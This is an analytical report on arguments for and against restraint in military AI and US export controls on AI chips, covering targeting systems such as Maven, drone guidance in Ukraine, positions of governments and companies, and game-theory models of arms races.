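# Arguments for and against restraint in military AI and export controls on AI technology

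## What are restraint and export controls meant to limit?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces or intelligence agencies use, for tasks ranging from ordering spare parts to guiding missiles. Governments disagree about both restraint and export controls. Restraint means that a state limits what its own forces and spies do with AI, either alone or by agreement with other states. Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or services go to certain places or users. The United States uses these controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, to keep advanced AI chips away from China, and so from its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

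A state that accepts restraint limits itself, while a state that imposes export controls limits others, so someone can support one policy without the other. People tend to treat the two disputes as one because both assume that AI will matter in war.

### Three kinds of military AI

The military use of AI with the most users is probably office work and analysis. The War Department (the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense) announced in May 2026 that over 1.3 million of its personnel had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. Such tools draft, search, translate and summarise.

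A decision-support system proposes targets, assessments or plans, and a person approves or rejects them. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the jobs for which US security agencies use Claude, the model made by his company, Anthropic. The same model can therefore be an office tool or a decision-support system, depending on what people do with its output. The usual worry about these systems is that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn human approval into a formality.

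One common definition of an autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is broad enough to include a ship's defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself once a sailor switches it to automatic. Others define the term more narrowly. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what it means.

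Suppose a drone films a truck parked under trees, a few kilometres behind a front line. Image-recognition software marks the truck as a probable military vehicle. Other software compares the location with radio intercepts and last week's footage, adds the truck to a list of proposed targets, and suggests which gun or attack drone could reach it. An officer reads the list, asks what else is nearby, and approves or refuses the strike. If the officer approves, a crew flies an attack drone into the truck. Engineers say this process has a human "in the loop" because a person decides whether to strike.

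In one variation of this example, jamming cuts the radio link over the last kilometre, and the drone's own software steers it onto the truck. The crew still chose the truck and only the end of the flight is automatic, which is roughly what people mean by a partially autonomous weapon. In a second variation, the system attacks everything on the list unless the officer presses a stop button. The officer supervises ("on the loop"), and how useful this is depends on the time available. A minute for one truck allows a real check, but a few seconds for each of forty trucks probably doesn't. In a third, the crew sends the drone to a ten-kilometre square to find and hit trucks of this type, and nobody is involved when the weapon picks its target.

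Even in that last case, people chose the area, the hour and the type of vehicle beforehand. States disagree about whether such choices amount to enough human control, meaning the ability of people to understand, limit and stop a system's use of force.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of war, covers every version of this strike. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, not civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the situation changes.

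The principle of distinction requires the attackers to determine whether the truck belongs to the enemy's army. If a family lives in the house beside it, proportionality requires them to weigh the military value of destroying the truck against the danger to the family, and precaution requires them to consider whether they could wait until it drives away. Software may be good at recognising trucks, but weighing a truck's value against a family's safety is a different kind of task, and it is the source of much of the unease about autonomous weapons.

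Few doubt that the law applies to AI. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper from China's State Council Information Office, explicitly accepts this. The dispute is over whether states should add to existing law.

### What forms can restraint take?

Advocates of further limits worry about several dangers besides unlawful strikes. One is escalation, an intended or unintended rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Another is the security dilemma, in which a state takes steps to protect itself, other states feel less safe and respond in kind, and all of them end up worse off. A third is domestic surveillance, which does not involve weapons.

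The traditional remedy is arms control, an agreement or mutual practice between states that limits developing, holding or using a weapon. CNAS, a Washington think tank, studied past attempts in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) and grouped the limits by stage in a weapon's life. States can deny others the underlying technology, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty is meant to do. They can also ban development and stockpiling, as with landmines, cap numbers, or regulate only the weapon's use in war. Some limits are set by binding treaties, some by custom, and a few by tacit understandings.

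For military AI, a ban would most likely cover some or all autonomous weapons. Limits on use would be milder, allowing a weapon only in certain areas, against certain targets, for a set time or with a person able to stop it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), have called for both "prohibitions and restrictions" (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Treaty talks have yet to produce either. In November, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN forum for the subject, had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate.

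A duty to test requires an armed force to show that a system works as intended in realistic conditions before anyone relies on it, but does not ban any weapon. A voluntary pledge is a public promise with no penalty for breaking it. A state can also set its own policy, as the United States has done with its directive on autonomy in weapons, but it can change that policy later.

The supplier's terms are another form of restraint, one that hardly existed for weapons before AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep monitoring its use and refusing requests, whereas a missile maker has little say over a missile after delivery. In 2026, for example, OpenAI agreed to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, but only through the cloud. It keeps them off "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's onboard computer, where they might be used in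 an autonomous weapon.

### Why is AI harder to limit than missiles, and why do export rules aim at chips?

AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, so CNAS thinks a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, though limits on particular uses might work. Missiles are easier to limit because they have one purpose, and governments can define them, count them and sometimes photograph them from space. The ban on permanently blinding lasers is also clear about what it forbids, and it still lets armies use "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily. A ban on all AI in war would be less clear and would leave armies no similar alternative. The same model that sorts insurance claims can sort intercepted communications, and a drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that doesn't.

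This makes it harder for parties to an agreement to verify that the others are complying. Inspectors would need to see software and how soldiers use it, and CNAS points out that such openness can expose a force's weaknesses.

In May 2026, the War Department made agreements for AI on its classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Most of them sell similar products to civilian customers. A rule about what such companies may build would affect hospitals and banks as well as armies, so a limit on military AI generally has to apply to how the technology is used.

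Export rules face a different problem, since they can only limit something that crosses a border and that a seller can withhold. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of a think-tank event, Huang divides AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and has an interest in selling them. He says China has twice as much energy as the United States and builds infrastructure much faster. Most of the world's roughly 1.4 million AI models are open source, so anyone can download them, and China is well ahead in open models. Applications can spread similarly. That leaves chips as the likeliest target for export rules, and Huang says the United States is "generations ahead" in them.

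Chips supply compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run models. They are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and customs officers can in principle stop shipments of them. *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, quotes Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling chips the "keystone in this archway" of the American position.

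Export rules can sometimes reach models as well as chips, if the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) on its own servers. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's latest models in June 2026, and that Anthropic responded by closing all public access to them. Export rules also don't stop every chip, though they reach chips better than they reach the rest of AI. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang admitted to senators that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, and that lawmakers worry that Chinese firms rent restricted computing power remotely.

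### Four combinations of view

Because the disputes are separate, there are four possible combinations of views on them. Each has a well-known proponent, at least approximately.

| | Deny China advanced chips | Sell, or oppose the controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt military AI fast** | China critics in the US Congress | Nvidia |
| **Limit military AI** | Anthropic | The Chinese government |

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), Mast argued that the result of the AI race "directly affects military competitiveness" against China. A month later, according to The Ripon Society (2026), he told a breakfast meeting that he would not sell China a fighter jet or an Abrams tank, and that the United States should think "very seriously" before selling China the most advanced chips. In a letter, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select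 Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party), argues for letting American companies "develop and deploy" advanced models while stopping the Party from using American technology.

The fit is good on chips but looser on military use. These statements are about winning and do not reject testing or human control of weapons, so a member of Congress could want both of those as well as speed. The Trump administration is harder to place. It wants fast adoption, and the War Department speaks of an "AI-first fighting force", but its policy on chips has been inconsistent. Oren Cass, an economist at the think tank American Compass, recounts that he opened his testimony to Mast's committee with the administration's own words, which called for foreign adversaries to go without advanced compute. Yet the administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a previous-generation chip, to selected Chinese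 customers in return for a 25% cut, according to Tom's Hardware. In June 2026 it tightened controls again by blocking sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China, which Moolenaar welcomed in a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026).

Huang said at the CSIS event that whoever applies AI "first and most" wins and that the United States "can't concede" the Chinese market, an argument that should be read with Nvidia's obvious commercial interest in mind. His remark about applying AI concerned industry in general, but it plausibly extends to military use, since Nvidia is also one of the eight suppliers to the classified networks. Huang would still limit sales to China. Tom's Hardware reports his view that China should not get Blackwell or Rubin, Nvidia's current and next generations of chip. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate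 that America should have the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Judging by these statements, Nvidia and its critics in Congress are closer than their tone suggests, and much of their disagreement is over chips a generation or so behind the best.

Anthropic's place in the table is the most awkward. Amodei backs "strong export controls on chips" and says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei supports nearly all military uses of AI except mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The refusal on surveillance sounds permanent, because Amodei calls mass surveillance of citizens incompatible with democratic values. The refusal on weapons might lapse as the technology improves. Amodei objects that today's models are too unreliable and that proper oversight doesn't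 exist yet, but grants that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence and offered to help improve them. The Pentagon blacklisted the company from military contracts over these refusals. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court upheld the decision in September.

The Chinese government wants states to set limits jointly. Its white paper calls for an international framework for military AI and for keeping "all relevant weapons systems" under human control, and it opposes export controls as "a tool for decoupling". In Global Times' *AI is humanity’s common asset* (2025), a foreign ministry spokesperson had already accused Washington of abusing such controls to suppress China.

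Both positions leave China some latitude. The word "relevant" leaves open which weapons China means. China is also building military AI, and its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, calls the military use of AI an irreversible trend in Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The white paper lists China's own export control law and describes its rules on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), which took effect in December 2024. Beijing objects to how Washington uses export controls. This objection does not mean China wants to buy from Nvidia, which Huang said China had also banned by December 2025.

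## What do armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for, and how well does it work?

Military AI may have the most users in office work, but the dispute over restraint is mostly about its use in finding targets, analysing intelligence and steering drones. A good deal of the public evidence on these uses suggests that AI makes the work faster, but very little shows how often the AI is right. Most of the figures come from officials who run the programmes or companies that sell the software. The United States publishes more than most countries, so its programmes are the easiest to examine.

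### The American push for speed

Secretary Pete Hegseth told the US military to become an "AI-first" force in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. The strategy set up seven projects to lead this change. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two projects serve intelligence. One of them, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours. The remaining two give AI models and agents to the department's three million staff.

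Hegseth wants new commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, but Congress set binding requirements of its own in the 2026 defence act, as Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. Hegseth groups testing and certification with other "policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also ties future funding mainly to how much people use each system and what it does for their missions. Managers therefore have a reason to push up the user counts that officials announce.

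President Trump extended the push to the intelligence agencies on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars": adopt AI faster, adapt commercial models from several suppliers, ensure that systems are reliable and controllable, and keep commanders accountable for lawful use. It gave the department 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons. It also requires that no company be able to switch off or alter a system that troops depend on without the government's approval. This clause seems to be a response to disputes with suppliers such as Anthropic.

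The June order puts more emphasis on testing than the January strategy does. It calls for "rigorous" testing, a test range for AI and standard test methods within 120 days. But the agencies write these methods themselves and send them to White House officials for review, and the order creates no outside check. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the order also revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the order's language on civil liberties as lip service.

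In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the "Super Intelligence Office". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that only the name changed and existing programmes continue as before.

### Office work on defence networks

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Grok and ChatGPT were added in August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Before the second Trump administration, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, mostly models built in-house. By September 2026, 1.7 million people used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to an official quoted by Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

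A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number from another official. A platform can't have more users in one week than it has ever had, so either the officials count users differently or one figure was out of date. Both figures are large, but neither measures whether anyone's work improved.

Much of this work is routine. Staff have built over 100,000 agents to help with their jobs. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials encouraging staff to draft reports to Congress with the platform. Mistakes in this work are embarrassing but rarely lethal. The stakes will rise as the department puts the same models on its secret and top-secret networks, as it plans to. The immediate obstacle is a shortage of computing power. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said he was scared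 by how quickly AI is going into everything, because neither the department nor industry has the capacity to run it all.

### How Maven works

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to get software to watch drone video, because the cameras were recording more than analysts could view. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data company, took over. Its main product today is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account of it. Suppose again that a drone films a truck parked under trees:

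1. Maven puts the video on a map together with satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
2. A computer-vision model recognises the truck as a possible target and draws a yellow box around it.
3. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
4. An algorithm lists the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the truck and ranks them by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
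5. A user chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. The user watches the result on the video feeds, and a further component helps to assess the damage.

The order of these steps is old, but they now happen in one program. Stanley recalled that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

Large language models also let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, search for patterns across thousands of detections, and request possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude did this work during the Iran war, according to CSIS. President Trump gave federal agencies six months to move away from Claude because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told reporters during the war that people always make the final decision on a strike, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US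 military engages targets*.

Maven has spread quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every Marine command gained access in October. The ceiling on Palantir's contract passed $1 billion in 2025, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management network.

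The best-known claims about its performance have very different origins:

| Claim | Who makes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Helped strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before | CSIS | Count of strikes in war |
| Helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days | Stanley (user), quoted by Harper | Count of strikes in war |
| About 20 people matched a targeting cell of over 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war | An assessment quoted by CSIS | Army exercises, 2023–24 |
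| Language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision | Anonymous official (user), quoted by CSIS | Interview for a book |
| The number of users doubles every six months | Palantir (vendor) | Company statement |

The Pentagon's counts support Palantir's claim about growth. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025, and doubling every six months would give roughly 50,000 by January 2026, which matches the official figure. The comparison with 2003 is less reliable because the recent team was in an exercise, while the earlier one was fighting a war.

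All five claims concern speed or scale. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, but that rate doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct. In tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. It did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training images. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024 and can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no accuracy figure. The case that Maven saves labour is therefore strong, but it remains unproven that it chooses targets as well as people do. Whether such systems lead to more civilian deaths is a separate question.

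### What AI does for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies collect far more material than their staff can read or watch. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a day of its images. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said his analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

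Machine translation lets an analyst search intercepted messages in a language that few colleagues speak. Image search finds every picture that seems to show a certain aircraft. Language models summarise long files and write first drafts of assessments. Maven also has a tool that helps officials decide which secrets they may share with allies, which is normally slow legal work. The June order requires agencies to exchange data and models with one another, so both good and flawed tools could spread quickly.

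When an object is rare, even accurate image-search software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agency has 100,000 images, of which 100 show a missile launcher. Its software finds 90 of the 100 launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 images, which is 999. The analyst therefore receives 1,089 flagged images, and more than nine in ten are false alarms. Careful checking can weed these out. The ten launchers that the software missed are more dangerous, because an analyst who looks only at flagged images will not see them.

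Errors in summaries are harder to notice. An original report might say that a source of unknown reliability heard about a troop movement from a cousin. A model may shorten this to "troops are moving", leaving out the doubt. If two agencies then summarise the same report, a third may mistake the summaries for independent confirmation. Fluent prose makes this worse because readers tend to take it as a sign of knowledge. Human analysts make these mistakes too, but software can repeat one across thousands of documents before anyone notices.

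Experience with AI seems to affect how much people trust it, but the relationship isn't linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to professionals. If it does, brief training could reduce distrust of AI but lead people to rely on it too much. According to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, the standard course for Maven operators is to last eight hours.

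### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine need a pilot, who watches the camera feed over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable. Jamming often breaks the radio link just before impact. Once the pilot has marked the target, AI guidance lets the drone finish the attack alone, as in the truck example.

Kateryna Bondar (2025) of CSIS, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that such guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A unit therefore needs fewer than one and a half drones per hit on average, instead of five to ten, which matters greatly to an army short of pilots.

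The numbers come largely from Ukrainian developers, officials and soldiers, not from a controlled trial. The baseline is also uncertain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds (2025) of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimate in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones fail to reach their target. The implied success rate of 20 to 40% is about twice Bondar's baseline, and would make the gain from AI closer to two- or threefold than fivefold. The units that receive the new drones may also be better trained, or may use them against easier targets. AI guidance very probably helps against jamming, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much.

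### What do Chinese purchase records show?

The PLA doesn't announce user numbers, so researchers read its contracts. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies were the biggest winners, but many awards went to universities and to younger private firms without a long history of military work. This suggests that the PLA is drawing on China's civilian AI industry more than it used to.

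Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company known for its open models. It also cited researchers in Xi'an who said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. This is a developer's claim about speed, much like the American ones, and doesn't show whether the assessments were good.

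Purchase records are useful because officials write them to buy things, not to impress foreigners. A tender shows what a unit wants and an award shows what it has paid for, but neither proves that the product arrived, worked or reached combat troops. The most secret purchases never appear in the records. The records support the view that the PLA is adopting AI widely, and some mention foreign chips, but they don't show how well the PLA can fight with AI.

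### A European example: Britain

The British Army's equivalent of Maven is ASGARD, a network that connects sensors, AI software and weapons. Soldiers tried it in an exercise in Estonia in May 2025, and the Ministry of Defence says it cut the time needed to find and strike a target from hours to minutes. This is again a user's claim, and it is based on an exercise rather than combat. The government plans to spend over £1 billion on a wider "digital targeting web". Britain also takes part in the American system. Hvylya, summarising reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, lists two British sites among more than 130 where Maven operates.

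### How can outsiders judge these programmes?

Auditors have the best access. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, can interview officials, read internal documents and compare what a department does with what it promised. In April 2025 it examined the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. Maven is now a central part of that plan. According to CSIS, the GAO found no framework to guide the work, no way to track progress towards concrete goals, duplicated effort among the services and little awareness of what earlier experiments had taught. In 2023 the GAO had found that the Pentagon lacked common guidance on buying AI.

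The House of Commons Defence Committee reached a similar verdict in January 2025 after taking evidence from witnesses. It concluded that the British armed forces still tended to treat AI as a novelty. Reviews like these are good at exposing bad management, but they seldom show whether a model can tell a truck from a tank, because how well a programme is run doesn't determine how accurate its software is.

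Operational tests come closer to answering that question. Testers give the system to ordinary troops, in realistic weather and against an opponent who uses jamming and decoys, and record what goes wrong. These tests are slow, and the US office that oversees them has lost much of its staff. The 30-day rule adds another difficulty, because if a new model replaces the old one every few months, the results of a six-month test describe software that nobody uses any more. Testers could rerun a fixed set of trials on each new version, which is presumably one purpose of the standard methods in the June order.

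Think tanks must rely on interviews, contract records, public demonstrations and whatever companies choose to show them. CSIS based part of its account of Maven on unpublished Palantir documents, which are a reasonable source for what the software does but poor evidence of how often it fails. Even friendly insiders find the secrecy excessive. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the administration was missing a chance to explain responsible use of AI to the public, leaving them to guess about autonomous weapons. In November, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts wanted the renamed AI office to publish as much as it used to.

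### Ranking the risks

Governments have little data on failures to help them decide which military uses of AI to worry about most. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Brookings paper by Melanie Sisson with replies from one American and two Chinese scholars, compares three methods for making that decision. Sisson is concerned with crises between states, which might begin with a technical fault or with a government's deliberate, accidental or unauthorised use of a system.

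One method of ranking risks is to multiply the probability of an event by the seriousness of its effects. For example, if surveillance software has a 20% chance each year of mistaking a fishing boat for a warship, and the harm would be 10 on some scale, the risk scores 2. A false warning of a missile attack might do 100,000 units of harm. It would score 100 and rank first if its yearly probability were one in a thousand, but it would score 1 and rank last if the probability were one in 100,000. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth. Sisson accepts that there is no agreed way to estimate such probabilities, and Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese respondents, attributes this to a lack of data about real failures. The method is therefore unreliable for rare disasters, which are the risks people most want to assess.

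Another method is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could set off a crisis. If analysts can think of thirty for command software and eight for surveillance drones, command software gets more attention. Analysts don't have to estimate probabilities, but a far-fetched scenario counts as much as a likely one, and splitting one scenario into two raises the count. The count also leaves out scenarios nobody has thought of. Sisson calls the resulting weights "incomplete approximations".

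The last method ranks systems by maturity, meaning how soon they will be ready for military use. Sun thinks this is the most practical method because it directs attention to what armies are about to deploy. Maven would rank well ahead of a fully autonomous drone swarm. But Sun objects that an immature technology can come into use suddenly, and language models did roughly that. Maturity is also a poor guide to danger, because a system that is ready for use can still be unreliable, and even a reliable one can do great damage if thousands of people use it carelessly.

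Governments can combine any of these methods with a judgement of how badly civilians would suffer. Sisson says there is no basis for preferring one method to the others, which gives little help to an official with a limited budget. Sun would start with systems close to deployment and keep watching the rest. He also suggests that militaries log their AI errors by type and effect, including when a drone misidentifies a target. This is probably the most useful idea in the exchange, because such logs would begin to supply the missing probabilities. Colin Kahl, the American respondent, proposes that the United States and China exchange their testing principles and procedures, but not their code.

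## Does a state that holds back on military AI become less safe?

The usual argument against taking the time to test military AI properly is that a rival won't wait. The Department of War's AI strategy predicts a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". If that is right, a state that holds back endangers its own people. But if its restraint would lead the rival to hold back too, both might be safer.

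### The case for speed

Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, gives several reasons why armies will hand more of the fighting to AI. No staff of human officers could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day. He thinks AI is already better than people at navigating, recognising targets and evading defences. Nobody can react fast enough to an attack by 10,000 drones or hypersonic missiles, so defences against one must be automatic. Chips are now so cheap that every drone can carry its own AI, which makes jamming less effective. A weapon without a crew can also be small, fast and disposable, and losing it kills nobody on its own side.

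Ferguson's main evidence is Ukraine, which makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. Ukraine says it hit about 180,000 Russian targets in May 2026. Ferguson puts Russia's losses at 35,000 soldiers a month and its recruitment at about 29,000. If Ukraine had renounced such weapons in 2022, it would probably have lost far more ground and people.

He draws the opposite lesson from the Iran war. He says the United States relied on expensive crewed ships and aircraft, had no large drone force, and "ultimately lost a war it should have won". He thinks limits would not help, because drone designs, chips and open models have already spread widely and rivals would cheat.

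American officials make similar arguments. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's research, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth has ordered a funding review for any exercise that doesn't use AI in a meaningful way. Officials also expect strength to deter attacks, and ExecutiveGov quotes one who called spending on new missile interceptors "peace through strength in action".

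Ferguson discloses that he has invested in Nvidia and many AI start-ups. His facts about Ukraine are mostly public, but they make a stronger case for cheap drones in huge numbers than for autonomy, since most small attack drones there still need a pilot. An army could buy millions of drones and still have people choose the targets. The Iran war also counts against the idea that fast decisions win wars, because Maven helped American forces strike much faster than before and, by Ferguson's account, they still lost.

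The argument from deterrence has a different weakness. Strength deters only if the other side can see it, and a rival cannot count software the way it can count missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that two states could each overrate their own AI and go to war expecting to win.

### The security dilemma

The main reply to the case for speed is that the rival will speed up too. Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, recalls Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asking what the United States should do if an enemy's machines make decisions faster than American officers, even if the decisions are bad. If it takes the obvious course and automates more, the enemy does the same. After a few rounds neither army is faster than the other, but both have commanders who can't follow the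 battle and may struggle to end it. When high-speed trading caused a similar problem on stock exchanges, regulators made them install "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator can impose such a halt on two armies.

Arming can still make sense in some cases. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who noted that a state may gain by making a rival feel less safe, for instance because the rival becomes more reluctant to attack. Arming backfires when the rival's response cancels the gain or makes war worse for both sides. Scharre's example is poison gas, which Germany developed in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Its use increased suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage.

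Ukraine may be another example, although drones have helped its defence. Ferguson reports that under a third of casualties were fatal in 2022–23, when artillery and bombs caused most of them. Drones now cause 70–80% of Russian casualties, and more than half are fatal. Russian tactics may explain part of the change. Even so, machines seem to protect soldiers mainly on the side that has more or better ones, and soldiers still at the front are not obviously safer once both armies have them.

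Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that talk of a race can create one, because each government treats the other's investment as proof of hostile plans and invests more itself. Chip controls may add to this suspicion.

### A game with two states

A simple game helps to show when each side of this argument is right. Two states choose whether to restrain themselves or race, and each ends up with a level of safety that depends on both choices. The numbers are invented, and the table gives them for one of the two states:

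| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 1 |
| **Race** | 4 or 2.5 | 2 |

The dispute is over how much a state gets by racing while its rival holds back. If it gets 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state then does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). Both states therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back. Promises don't help, because each state would gain by breaking its own.

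If a state that races alone gets only 2.5, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Mutual restraint is now stable, because a state that expects restraint gets 3 by holding back too and only 2.5 by racing. Mutual racing is also stable, because no state wants to hold back alone.

The choice then depends on the chance, *p*, that the rival holds back. On average, restraint yields 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and racing yields 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60% should race, even if it would much rather that neither side did.

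In both games the state that restrains alone gets the worst result, so Ferguson and Hegseth are right about a rival that will race regardless. But a state can reduce how much it needs to trust its rival. In the stag hunt, if good defences raise the result of restraining alone from 1 to 1.5, the threshold falls from two-thirds to a half.

The length of a lead may matter more. Suppose each year is scored as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the rival notices and catches up after one year, and both then race for nine more. The state that raced first scores 4 + 9 × 2 = 22 over the decade, while mutual restraint would have given it 30. The state that held back in the first year scores 19, only one less than if both had raced from the start. Restraint is now the better choice if the chance that the rival will also restrain itself is above one in nine. Racing against a restrained rival scores higher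 than mutual restraint only if the lead lasts more than five years. All this assumes that no war starts while one state is behind, which a country that borders Russia may be unwilling to assume.

Arbel and Tokson think leads in AI models are short. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, because competitors had learned from o1 that the approach was worth pursuing. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because those depend on factories and on skills that nobody can copy from a paper. Drone production is probably closer to stealth aircraft, so falling a little behind in models could be less risky for a state than falling a little behind in drone factories.

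### Which weapons fit which game?

AI guidance that lets a drone keep flying through jamming fits the prisoner's dilemma. An army at war gains from it immediately, and would gain even more if the enemy didn't have it. Appeals for restraint are unlikely to work unless there is some penalty for ignoring them.

Guns that shoot down incoming missiles hardly fit either game. Such a gun on a ship threatens only those attacking the ship, so both sides can have one without either being much worse off. The same is true of most office software.

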